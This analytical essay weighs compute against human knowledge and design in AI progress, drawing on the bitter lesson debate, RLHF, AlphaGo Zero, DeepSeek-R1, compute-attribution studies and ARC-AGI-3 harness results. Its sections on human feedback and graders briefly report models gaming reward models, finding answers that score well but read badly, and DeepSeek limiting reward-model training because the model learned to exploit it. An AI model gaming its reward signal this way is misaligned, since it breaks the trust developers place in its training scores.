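Part of the loss in the scaling formula falls only when developers train on more text, and people wrote most of the training text used so far. A language model that improves with scale therefore draws on more human knowledge as well as more compute, so both sides of the dispute can cite its success as evidence.

### Whose knowledge counts

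Sutton's 2019 essay warned researchers against building their own knowledge of a field into a system. Anna Rogers, who studies language processing, noticed that this warning leaves out the human knowledge that enters through the training data. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), she suggests that language models may even be evidence against the bitter lesson, because their success depends on the scale of human data as well as computation.

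She thinks the games in Sutton's essay misled his readers. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs, choose which positions to practise, and rely on every result equally. But someone has to write text, developers have to use what already exists, and the quality of the text depends on what its writer stood to gain.

Rogers also argues that developers put hand-made knowledge back into models when they choose the training text. In "data ablations", they compare selections of training data and keep whichever scores best on benchmarks chosen beforehand. She sees little difference between writing hundreds of patterns by hand, as programmers once did, and collecting hundreds of examples of each pattern. She also cites OpenAI's privileged access to FrontierMath data when it reported early results on that test. If a company with so much talent resorts to this, she reasons, task-specific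 human knowledge must still be the best strategy.

Her last point is that language has a few very common patterns and a great many rare ones, so almost any large sample covers the common ones but misses some of the rare ones. Developers don't know which patterns are missing, so they can only fix failures one by one as users find them.

Sutton accepts much of this. He said in a 2025 podcast, which Rogers quotes, that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He wondered whether systems that learn from experience would overtake them once the data ran out. Rogers thinks such systems cannot replace language models where human knowledge is itself what the model has to learn, and wants the field to start rewarding the people who supply that knowledge.

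Her comparison between choosing data and programming patterns is less convincing. A programmer has to know a rule to write it down, but someone choosing text only has to recognise that it is relevant. The model can then find patterns that this person could not have stated, as Othello-GPT did when it divided the pieces into "mine" and "yours". Still, her main point is right. Language models show that compute can achieve more than the knowledge researchers could write into a program, but they also rely on far more human knowledge, which they learn from what other people wrote.

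### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) go further in their *Science* article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They group large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered, and think it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents at all. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a model condenses an enormous body of text in a similar way. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

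They conclude that scaling won't turn large models into agents. An agent can build new models of a changing world, revise them as evidence arrives and set itself new goals. A large model reproduces the probabilities in its training data, so it should be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones. But they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have an agent's abilities, so they do not defend the insufficiency claim in its general form.

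Physicists rely on calculus that other people developed and are still agents, so dependence on other people's knowledge can't be what separates a technology from an agent. The argument that models do worst in new situations is more important, and it describes pre-training well. But developers now also train models to get answers right, whether or not those answers are common. Recent proofs of open Erdős conjectures and GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games are hard to reconcile with that argument, though both come from fields where a computer can check the result. The argument has been more accurate in other fields, and even GPT-5 still made up facts when it didn't know the answer.

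In May 2026, Farrell and his co-author Cosma Shalizi repeated in *AI as Social Technology* that it is a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. James Evans, another co-author, now gives models a more active role. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) treat a model as both an instrument for measuring a culture and a new actor that changes it, though they still don't think it resembles a human mind.

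### What synthetic data can add

Developers who run short of human text can train on text written by a model. Rogers argues that this solves nothing, because that model relies on the same human knowledge.

She is right if developers train a model on its own unfiltered output. Suppose a model answers one type of question correctly a fifth of the time. If it writes 1,000 answers and trains on all of them, 800 will be wrong, and the training will only reinforce how it already answers. But if a computer can check the answers, developers can train on only the 200 correct ones. These data are more accurate than the model's usual output because the checker has added information about which answers are true.

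AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems, shows how far a program can go by learning from experience after starting with human examples. Silver and Sutton (2025) report in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs. The human proofs were only about a thousandth of the total. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

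Synthetic data can therefore reduce the need for human text wherever a reliable checker exists. No such checker exists for whether a condolence letter is tactful, so Rogers's objection still applies to much of what people write to each other.

### How human feedback works

When developers want a model to write better letters, they usually ask people which of several versions is best. The standard procedure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers started with GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors to write examples and judge outputs.

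1. **Examples.** The contractors wrote good responses to a range of requests, and the model trained on these in the same way as on any other text. This dataset had about 13,000 requests.
2. **Ranked answers.** For some 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking four answers gives six pairs to compare, and ranking nine gives 36.
3. **A reward model.** A second network learned from these pairs to give each answer a score that predicts which one a contractor would prefer.
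4. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model answered about 31,000 more requests, the reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. This step needed no new human judgements.

(Ouyang and colleagues count the second and third steps as one.) The reward model's loss on a pair of answers is

loss = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here r₁ is the score of the answer the contractor preferred and r₂ is the score of the other. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the reward model assigns this preference a probability of 73%, and its loss is 0.31. If the contractor had preferred the other answer, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have changed the scores much more.

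A reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, and a language model that practises against it for long enough can find answers that score well and read badly. The last step therefore includes a penalty for drifting from the model that came out of the first step:

reward = r − β ln(p_new / p_old)

The two probabilities are the ones the new and old models assign to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely loses 2.3β from its score, so it has to be enough of an improvement to offset the loss.

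### What InstructGPT showed

OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was first given a few examples of how to respond. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

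The additional training took little computation. Pre-training GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is the amount of calculation a machine does in a day at a quadrillion operations a second. For the largest InstructGPT, training on the examples took 4.9 petaflop-days and reinforcement learning took 60, which together added less than 2%. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on this kind of training was then a better investment than building larger models, at least for the tasks their customers had.

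In 2022, this was strong evidence that design and human context matter more than compute, if "design" includes the design of training. But the small model did not become as capable as the large one, and its training relied on a larger network, a reward model with 6 billion parameters. Two other studies from that year separate preference from ability. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), models had to follow a person's feedback and remove the offensive words from a sentence.

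| Model | About 1.3 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 1.1% correct | 38.5% correct |
| InstructGPT | 2.5% correct | 35.6% correct |

*Instruction Induction* (2022) gave models several examples of a task and asked them to state the instruction behind it, which is close to working out what somebody wants. Training on human feedback helped only when the model was large enough. The largest InstructGPT, which had this training, reached at least 75% of human performance on 13 of 24 tasks, while the original GPT-3 did far worse at the same size. Smaller models could not state the instructions even after training to follow them.

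InstructGPT also learned only a limited kind of human context. Contractors judged requests that other people had written, without seeing where the answers would appear or what the writers needed them for. OpenAI at first asked them to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this required too much guessing about how people would use the answers. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73% of the time. The model learned roughly how about 40 people thought a typical request should be answered, which is valuable general knowledge but doesn't include a particular user's circumstances.

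InstructGPT learned to apply some of its developers' instructions to contractors too literally. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged because they had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

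### Learning Go without human games

Su's essay claims that a system cannot understand what people do unless the data also record how they think. The best evidence against a general version of this claim comes from a program that had no records of people.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, received only the rules. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. At first both are random. The program uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 possible continuations, which usually finds better moves than the network suggested. After the game, training adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices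 and its estimate closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides the next search to even better moves.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It used four specialised chips in that match, while the older program used 48. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same method with human games and hand-made features added.

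In another comparison that bears directly on Su's premise, the researchers trained a second network with the same architecture to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered many standard human sequences and later preferred some that professionals had never used. Mastering the game evidently did not require a record of human behaviour, with or without the reasoning behind it.

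The program still depended on human design. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added more than 600 points to its rating, and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point advantage wins about 97% of games. Much of the improvement therefore came from ideas about how to learn, which is what Sutton wants researchers to work on.

Go is also unusually easy to learn from scratch. Even a game between two random players ends with a winner, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from in its first game. By contrast, a network that produced random text would almost never answer a question correctly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts.

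### Reasoning from scored answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided this problem by starting with a model that had already learned from human text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the experiment. The researchers skipped the usual stage of training on human-written examples and trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

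For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, including its working. A program gave points for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format, but nobody judged the working. Training then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, and the others earn 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same score, so the model learns nothing from that question.

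The model's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and it began to check its steps, go back and try other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" far more often. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025), other researchers also reported longer answers and self-correction in a small model that works with images.

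DeepSeek's researchers write that the model developed these strategies autonomously, but they also give reasons to doubt it. The pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of human reasoning, and some web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. They explain that pre-training enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. This resembles Pachocki's view that later training brings out abilities the predictor already has, although a rise in average accuracy can't show whether the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The researchers' design choices also mattered, since accuracy jumped when they doubled the maximum length of an answer late in training.

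R1-Zero is therefore weaker evidence against Su's premise than AlphaGo Zero is. It shows that people don't have to write examples of reasoning especially for the model, but not that the model could have learned to reason without any examples. However, Su assumed that such examples hardly existed, and the web turned out to contain enough of them.

DeepSeek made a second model, R1, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, trained on other kinds of writing, and rewarded answers that a reward model scored as helpful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which describes R1's training as the standard reference for reasoning models, presents the added examples mainly as a way to fix the format and keep training stable. DeepSeek's own account puts more emphasis on what users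 like to read.

| Test | What it measures | R1-Zero | R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | Following explicit instructions | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Answers that a judge prefers | 24.7 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | Answers that a judge prefers, on harder requests | 53.6 | 92.3 |

The extra training hardly changed R1's ability in mathematics and science, but it greatly improved how well the model followed instructions and how highly a judge rated its answers. The judge in the last two tests is a language model standing in for people, so the exact scores deserve some caution. Even so, the table suggests that a system can learn to solve problems from a checker alone, but needs some source of human preferences to learn to be useful to people.

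### Who writes the questions and the graders

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks moves human work from writing answers to choosing questions and building graders. For this training, DeepSeek collected 26,000 questions in mathematics, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, along with programming tasks. It left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check. Many programming problems had no official tests, so a model wrote candidate tests and the researchers used people's past correct and incorrect solutions to decide which to keep.

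People's choices determine what such a system can practise. AlphaProof could train on proofs because people had already built the software that checks them. DeepSeek's researchers admit that reliable graders are hard to build for tasks such as writing. They used a reward model to judge helpfulness only in the last 400 steps of training, because the model being trained learned to exploit it over longer runs.

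Companies now sell reinforcement-learning environments, practice versions of a web browser, a spreadsheet or some other workplace tool with a scoring rule attached. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes this trade as a sign that something is missing from current AI. He argues that rehearsing every piece of software in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars that developers pay doctors and scientists for questions and worked answers. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, when experts helped to program their knowledge as rules.

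Patel illustrates the problem with the example of a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told the biologist that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that a job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which change from day to day. A human assistant can learn them from a few remarks, without anyone building a training programme for each.

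He is right about what current training leaves out, but his dilemma is too simple. As he acknowledges, teaching a common tool once may be more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it at work, even if each copy could. A reader also replied that practice in enough different environments might produce a general ability to adapt to new ones, much as pre-training on enough text produced broad knowledge of the world. The hand-made environments would then be needed only temporarily. Epoch AI found that systems still struggled to improve from their own attempts in mid-2026, which suggests that training had not yet produced this general ability.

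### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton think AI systems should learn mainly from their own experience. In a Heidelberg talk reported by Physics World, Silver said that giving a machine existing human knowledge does not answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

Silver and Sutton give three reasons why human data is not enough. First, developers have used, or will soon have used, most of the data good enough to improve a strong system, and no human text contains a theorem that nobody has discovered. Second, a system that relies on human judges cannot learn a better strategy from them if they fail to see that it is better. Third, a system that imitates people also learns their mistakes. A machine that had learned from the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and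 it could have discovered the error only by testing its beliefs against the world.

They want agents that learn continuously over months or years and receive "grounded" rewards, meaning signals that come from the consequences of an action. For example, a person who bakes a cake and reports how it tastes supplies a grounded reward, while an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is judging it in advance. If a user asks to get fitter, a network could combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a score, and the user's reported satisfaction could correct that score whenever it rewarded the wrong thing.

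The proposal's weakness is that experience can accumulate slowly. AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games to beat its predecessor 100–0, but a fitness assistant observes only one night of sleep a day. Collecting 4.9 million nights would take about 13,400 years with one person, or a year with 13,400 people, who would differ from each other in ways that Go games don't. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from simulated problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They believe today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is a good enough foundation for that move, but most of their examples of success still come from games, mathematics and code.

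Mistakes also do more harm outside a game. Rogers asks who would bear the consequences if a company trained its customer-service chatbot on live customers. Choosing the reward signal is also risky, since Silver and Sutton's list of possible rewards includes profit and "likes". Ouyang and colleagues had already pointed out that a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which its users may not want.

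### The cost of starting again

After Sutton criticised language models on Patel's podcast, Andrew Trask's newsletter published a reply, *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, which his organisation OpenMined republished. The reply accepts Sutton's observation that babies and animals don't learn by imitating text, but argues that babies inherit brains that evolution has already prepared for learning. A machine without human knowledge would have to repeat evolution's search, which might take more than 10⁵⁰ operations, compared with around 10²⁶ for current models.

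The essay does not derive its larger figure, but it mentions 4.5 billion years and about 10³⁰ living organisms. Together they imply:

4.5 × 10⁹ years × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds per year × 10³⁰ organisms = 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ organism-seconds

10⁵⁰ operations / 1.4 × 10⁴⁷ organism-seconds = about 700 operations per organism per second

Nearly all of those organisms are microbes, which have no nerve cells, yet OpenMined says that it is accounting for neural activity. We could instead count only animals with nervous systems, and assume that 10²¹ of them are alive at any time, mostly tiny worms with 300 nerve cells each. If each cell does the equivalent of 1,000 operations a second, the total over 600 million years is about 6 × 10⁴² operations. These assumptions are also very rough, but they lower the estimate by a factor of about 17 million.

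Even the lower figure is about 60 million billion times what a current model uses. If compute for the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach that level in about 28 years and 10⁵⁰ in about 40, though cost would surely stop the growth long before then. So the reply would succeed on either estimate if learning without human knowledge really meant repeating evolution.

There is little reason to think that a training algorithm would need as much computation as evolution used to produce human intelligence. Evolution was inefficient at this because it selected for survival and reproduction, and most of its trials had nothing to do with intelligence. It also passed on hardly anything that an animal learned during its life, whereas a training algorithm can use every attempt to adjust every parameter. AlphaGo Zero took days to surpass the level of play that humans had reached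 over thousands of years, and this did not require simulating the evolution of Go players.

The reply works better as an argument about where to start. After training on human text, DeepSeek's model solved 15.6% of competition problems, which gave reinforcement learning successes to build on. Designers might find another route from random output to a first correct answer, perhaps by rewarding partial progress, but human text already provides a practical one. Silver and Sutton's own example, AlphaProof, began with human proofs, apparently for the same reason.

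OpenMined also disputes that human data is running out, because hospitals, companies and research institutions hold far more data than the public web. It estimates the world's digital data at 180 zettabytes, roughly a billion times what today's models train on. But that total counts all stored data, including data that contains little knowledge, such as security footage of an empty car park. OpenMined also has an interest in this conclusion, since it promotes technology for giving AI systems access to private data. Still, records of how a hospital or a business works would fill some of the gaps that Rogers and Patel describe.

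### An environment is not a conversation

Su and Sutton both say that machines must learn by interacting. Su wants a system to question people about their purposes, whereas Sutton wants it to act and observe the results, which need not involve people.

| Source of learning | What the system finds out | What it can learn about a user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A game against itself | Who won | Nothing |
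| A checker for answers | Whether the answer is right | Nothing beyond the question |
| A paid rater | Which answer the rater prefers | What people in general tend to want |
| A user's report of the result | Whether the advice helped | What works for this person |
| A user's explanation | Why the person wants it | The purpose behind the request |

AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero are evidence about the first two rows. They show that interaction with an environment can produce abilities nobody demonstrated, which counts against the claim that machines need people to explain every skill. They don't show that a machine can find out what a particular person needs without asking, because neither system had a person it could ask.

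Silver and Sutton note that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that human interaction is part of that experience. A user who reports that a cake was too sweet is part of the agent's environment, just as an oven is. But the agent learns from this report only that something went wrong. It might need many more cakes to discover that the user is baking for a diabetic father, which it could have learned by asking one question.

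Developers can train a model to ask such questions. When DeepSeek used a language model to judge which answers were more helpful, it instructed the judge that asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request was better than answering on assumptions. People described the behavior of Su's consultant in one sentence of those instructions, and the reasoning model was supposed to learn it through reinforcement learning.

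## How much progress came from compute and how much from design

The priority claim, that design and human context now yield more progress than compute and algorithms, is quantitative, so it should in principle be testable. Several groups have estimated how much of the recent progress in AI came from more compute and how much from better methods, and their estimates differ enormously. They disagree partly because the data are poor and partly because "matters more" has at least three meanings.

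Three questions about compute and design can have different answers: how much of the difference in scores between models goes along with differences in compute, whether a company's next million dollars would achieve more if spent on chips or on designers, and how far AI would have got without the extra compute or without the better designs. For example, if every laboratory used the same excellent software, the software would explain none of the differences between their models, even if no model could run without it.

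### Why the percentages don't add up

Suppose a laboratory increases its training compute tenfold and also finds methods that need only a quarter as much compute for the same performance. The table shows its "effective compute", the amount it would have needed to get the same performance with its old methods.

| | Old methods | Better methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old budget | 1 | 4 |
| Ten times the budget | 10 | 40 |

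The total gain is 39, but no single share of it is due to compute, because compute and methods multiply each other, so correct calculations give different figures. If we add the larger budget first, compute accounts for 9 of the 39, or 23%. If we add the better methods first, compute accounts for 36, or 92%. Removing one factor at a time doesn't divide the gain either, because the laboratory would lose 92% of it without the larger budget and 77% without the better methods, which adds up to 169%. Averaging the two orders gives compute 58%, and using logarithms gives it 62%.

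The manager also can't use them to decide what to do next. Doubling either the budget or the efficiency of the methods would take the laboratory from 40 to 80, so she should choose whichever is cheaper.

### The "secret sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading developers have techniques of their own that get more out of the same compute. For each model they had an estimate of its training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard set of exam questions. They fitted this equation:

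ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The variable y is the score after a correction for guessing, and the left side of the equation is the log-odds of y. Using ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.789, which would take a model from 50% to 69%. The period term measures progress that all developers share, the developer term measures what one company does better than others, and the remainder is specific to the individual model.

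The equation can also express each effect as an equivalent change in compute. Shared progress added 0.692 to the log-odds between the first and last periods. Since 0.692 / 0.789 = 0.877, this had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^0.877, or about 7.5.

Compute explained 32% of the differences among all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Developers' own techniques explained 14 to 34%, depending on which models the researchers included, and shared progress explained only 3 to 10%. In the full sample, the remaining 47% of the variation was specific to individual models. Shared progress explained little because every developer benefited from it, so it could only account for differences between older and newer models. Compute varied far more, with a model at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th.

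Compute looks much more important among the best models, where Mertens and colleagues credit it with 80 to 90% of performance. They compare the top models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. They also compare the smallest models from major developers that could score at least 15%. The table gives the rounded contributions to each change in log-odds.

| | Best models | Smallest models above 15% |
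| --- | --- | --- |
| First and last model | Llama 2 70B, GPT-4.5 | Flan UL2, Minitron 4B |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | up about 5,000-fold | down 50-fold |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Contribution of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Contribution of developers' techniques | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Contribution of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

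The two results measure different things. At the frontier, companies increased compute so much that the increase alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. In the comparison of small models, the score stays roughly constant while compute falls, so only better methods can make up for the lost compute.

Even the small models depend partly on compute. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller model to imitate the original. The study's estimate leaves out the compute used to train the original, so some of the apparent gain from technique came from that earlier compute.

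The frontier result depends heavily on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is probably too high. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, says that the next model, GPT-5, would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the historical trend. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the estimate, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the improvement. Compute was also the largest contributor when Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, although the published contributions in that version don't add up to the published total.

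A more serious limitation is that the study left out reasoning models because its data didn't include the compute a model uses while answering. It therefore omits the change in training that contributed most to progress after late 2024. When the analysis included the ten excluded reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

### Measuring methods in units of compute

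In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for improvements of this kind, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach some score and a new one needs 25, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. Davidson's team studied ways to improve a model without expensive retraining, but researchers now also apply the idea to training methods.

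Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used it to estimate how fast methods improve. They started from the statistical framework behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and assumed that

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain from better methods was

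e^(0.297 / 0.168) = about 6

This means that a developer could reach the same capability each year with a sixth of the compute needed the year before. But the plausible range for this yearly reduction runs from a factor of 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The range is wide because k divides an exponent, so a small error in k has a very large effect on the estimate. The Llama 2 models alone give an estimate of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 20. If extra compute improves models only slightly, better methods must account for more of the improvement.

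Ho and colleagues' figures also give a rough split of progress at the frontier. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have supplied about 0.3 units of that if compute had stayed constant. That is slightly more than half, but with their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units, the share could be anywhere from 18% to 91%. Mertens and colleagues' result for the frontier is just about compatible with the lower end.

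Other estimates don't narrow this down much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys the literature, finds figures from 1.1× to 300× a year, and offers a guess of 10×, with a likely range of 2× to 50×. Even estimates that agree may do so by accident, because some of them measure the cost of training a model and others the cost of using one, as the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out.

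### A better model from less compute

GPT-5 is the clearest case of better methods outweighing compute. Earlier generations of GPT had each been around a hundred times larger than the one before. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

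On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a difference of about a year's normal progress at the frontier. With their average value of k, scaling up GPT-4.5 to reach GPT-5's score would have taken about 28 times as much training compute (e^(0.56 / 0.168)). The values of k for the three Llama families give multiples from 16 to just over 100.

Training compute therefore explains none of the difference between these two models, since the better one used less of it. OpenAI evidently also thought that further effort was better put into post-training. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, which would have been a good reason to change its approach.

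GPT-5 still relied on compute, though. Its score of 2.65 is for the high reasoning setting, which uses extra compute on every answer, and post-training takes compute too. Epoch AI also doubted that OpenAI would repeat the saving with GPT-6. Developers can gain more from a new method than from scale for a while, but if the method works, they soon have a reason to scale it up too.

### Methods that need scale to pay off

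Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether researchers keep finding improvements that save compute for everyone, as an estimate such as "six times a year" suggests. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks with and without particular improvements and found that most raised efficiency less than twofold. The improvements also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

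The largest gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, with the transformer. This gain grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending these trends to the larger training runs of 2023 gives a factor of 352. Dividing the training budget better between model size and the amount of text, as the Chinchilla researchers advised, gives a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues can account for.

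The factor of 352 is far from certain, because none of the study's networks had more than 30 million parameters. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the study, called its extrapolation over five orders of magnitude heroic. The pattern is still plausible, and it means that progress can't be divided between compute and design with one percentage. The transformer would have been a much more modest improvement if budgets had stayed small, and the budgets of 2023 would have achieved much less if researchers had kept using LSTMs.

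The measured rate of progress also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient design. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. This weakens the case that better algorithms will keep AI improving after spending levels off, because part of what looks like algorithmic progress would then stop too.

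Training text may have mattered more than network design, but Gundlach and colleagues did not run experiments on it. In September 2026, Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reported an experiment that combined published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, the newest text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newest design only as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The newer collections were much larger, and their makers filtered them more carefully, for example with a program trained to predict which text would improve a model.

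This supports Rogers's view that choosing data puts knowledge into a model, although here a program did much of the choosing. But the experiment used very small models and ten fairly easy tests. Dwarkesh acknowledges that larger models may need less careful data selection. Many model design improvements are also meant to stop enormous training runs from breaking down, and an experiment on small runs can't measure that benefit.

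### One model in two harnesses

All these studies compare models that developers trained differently. To measure the effect of the harness, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change only the software around it. The best recent example comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games.

ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and used the median number of actions on each level as its human baseline. People could solve all the games. When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% in a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning. Preserving the reasoning added about 37 points to the same model's score, compared with the roughly 62 points gained from six months of new models.

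ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each move, and published the cost of every run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
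| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the standard harness but less than one in the other, so the value of using more compute when answering depended almost entirely on the harness. No compute-equivalent gain can be calculated from these figures, because no amount of effort in the standard harness matched even the worst result in the other. The Next Web noted that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the other harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. The better harness also cost less at every setting.

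For a manager, this is strong evidence in favour of design. Few investments in compute could match what OpenAI had done with GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing two settings had produced a similar improvement, and the model also wrote only a sixth as much text.

But the harness doesn't account for all of the improvement. OpenAI explains that it trains its models to keep their private reasoning throughout a task, so the standard harness removes reasoning they have learned to rely on. The same settings might help much less with a model trained to work without them. OpenAI reported the full comparison only for Sol, so we don't know whether the settings would have substantially raised GPT-5.5's score, which was 0.4% in the official harness.

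### Whether harness gains last

If better models make a good harness unnecessary, the priority claim describes at most a temporary opportunity. OpenAI's and ARC Prize's results together give a rough indication of whether this is happening. Both rows of the table show results at maximum reasoning effort.

| | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25 points |
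| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 98.6% | 36 points |

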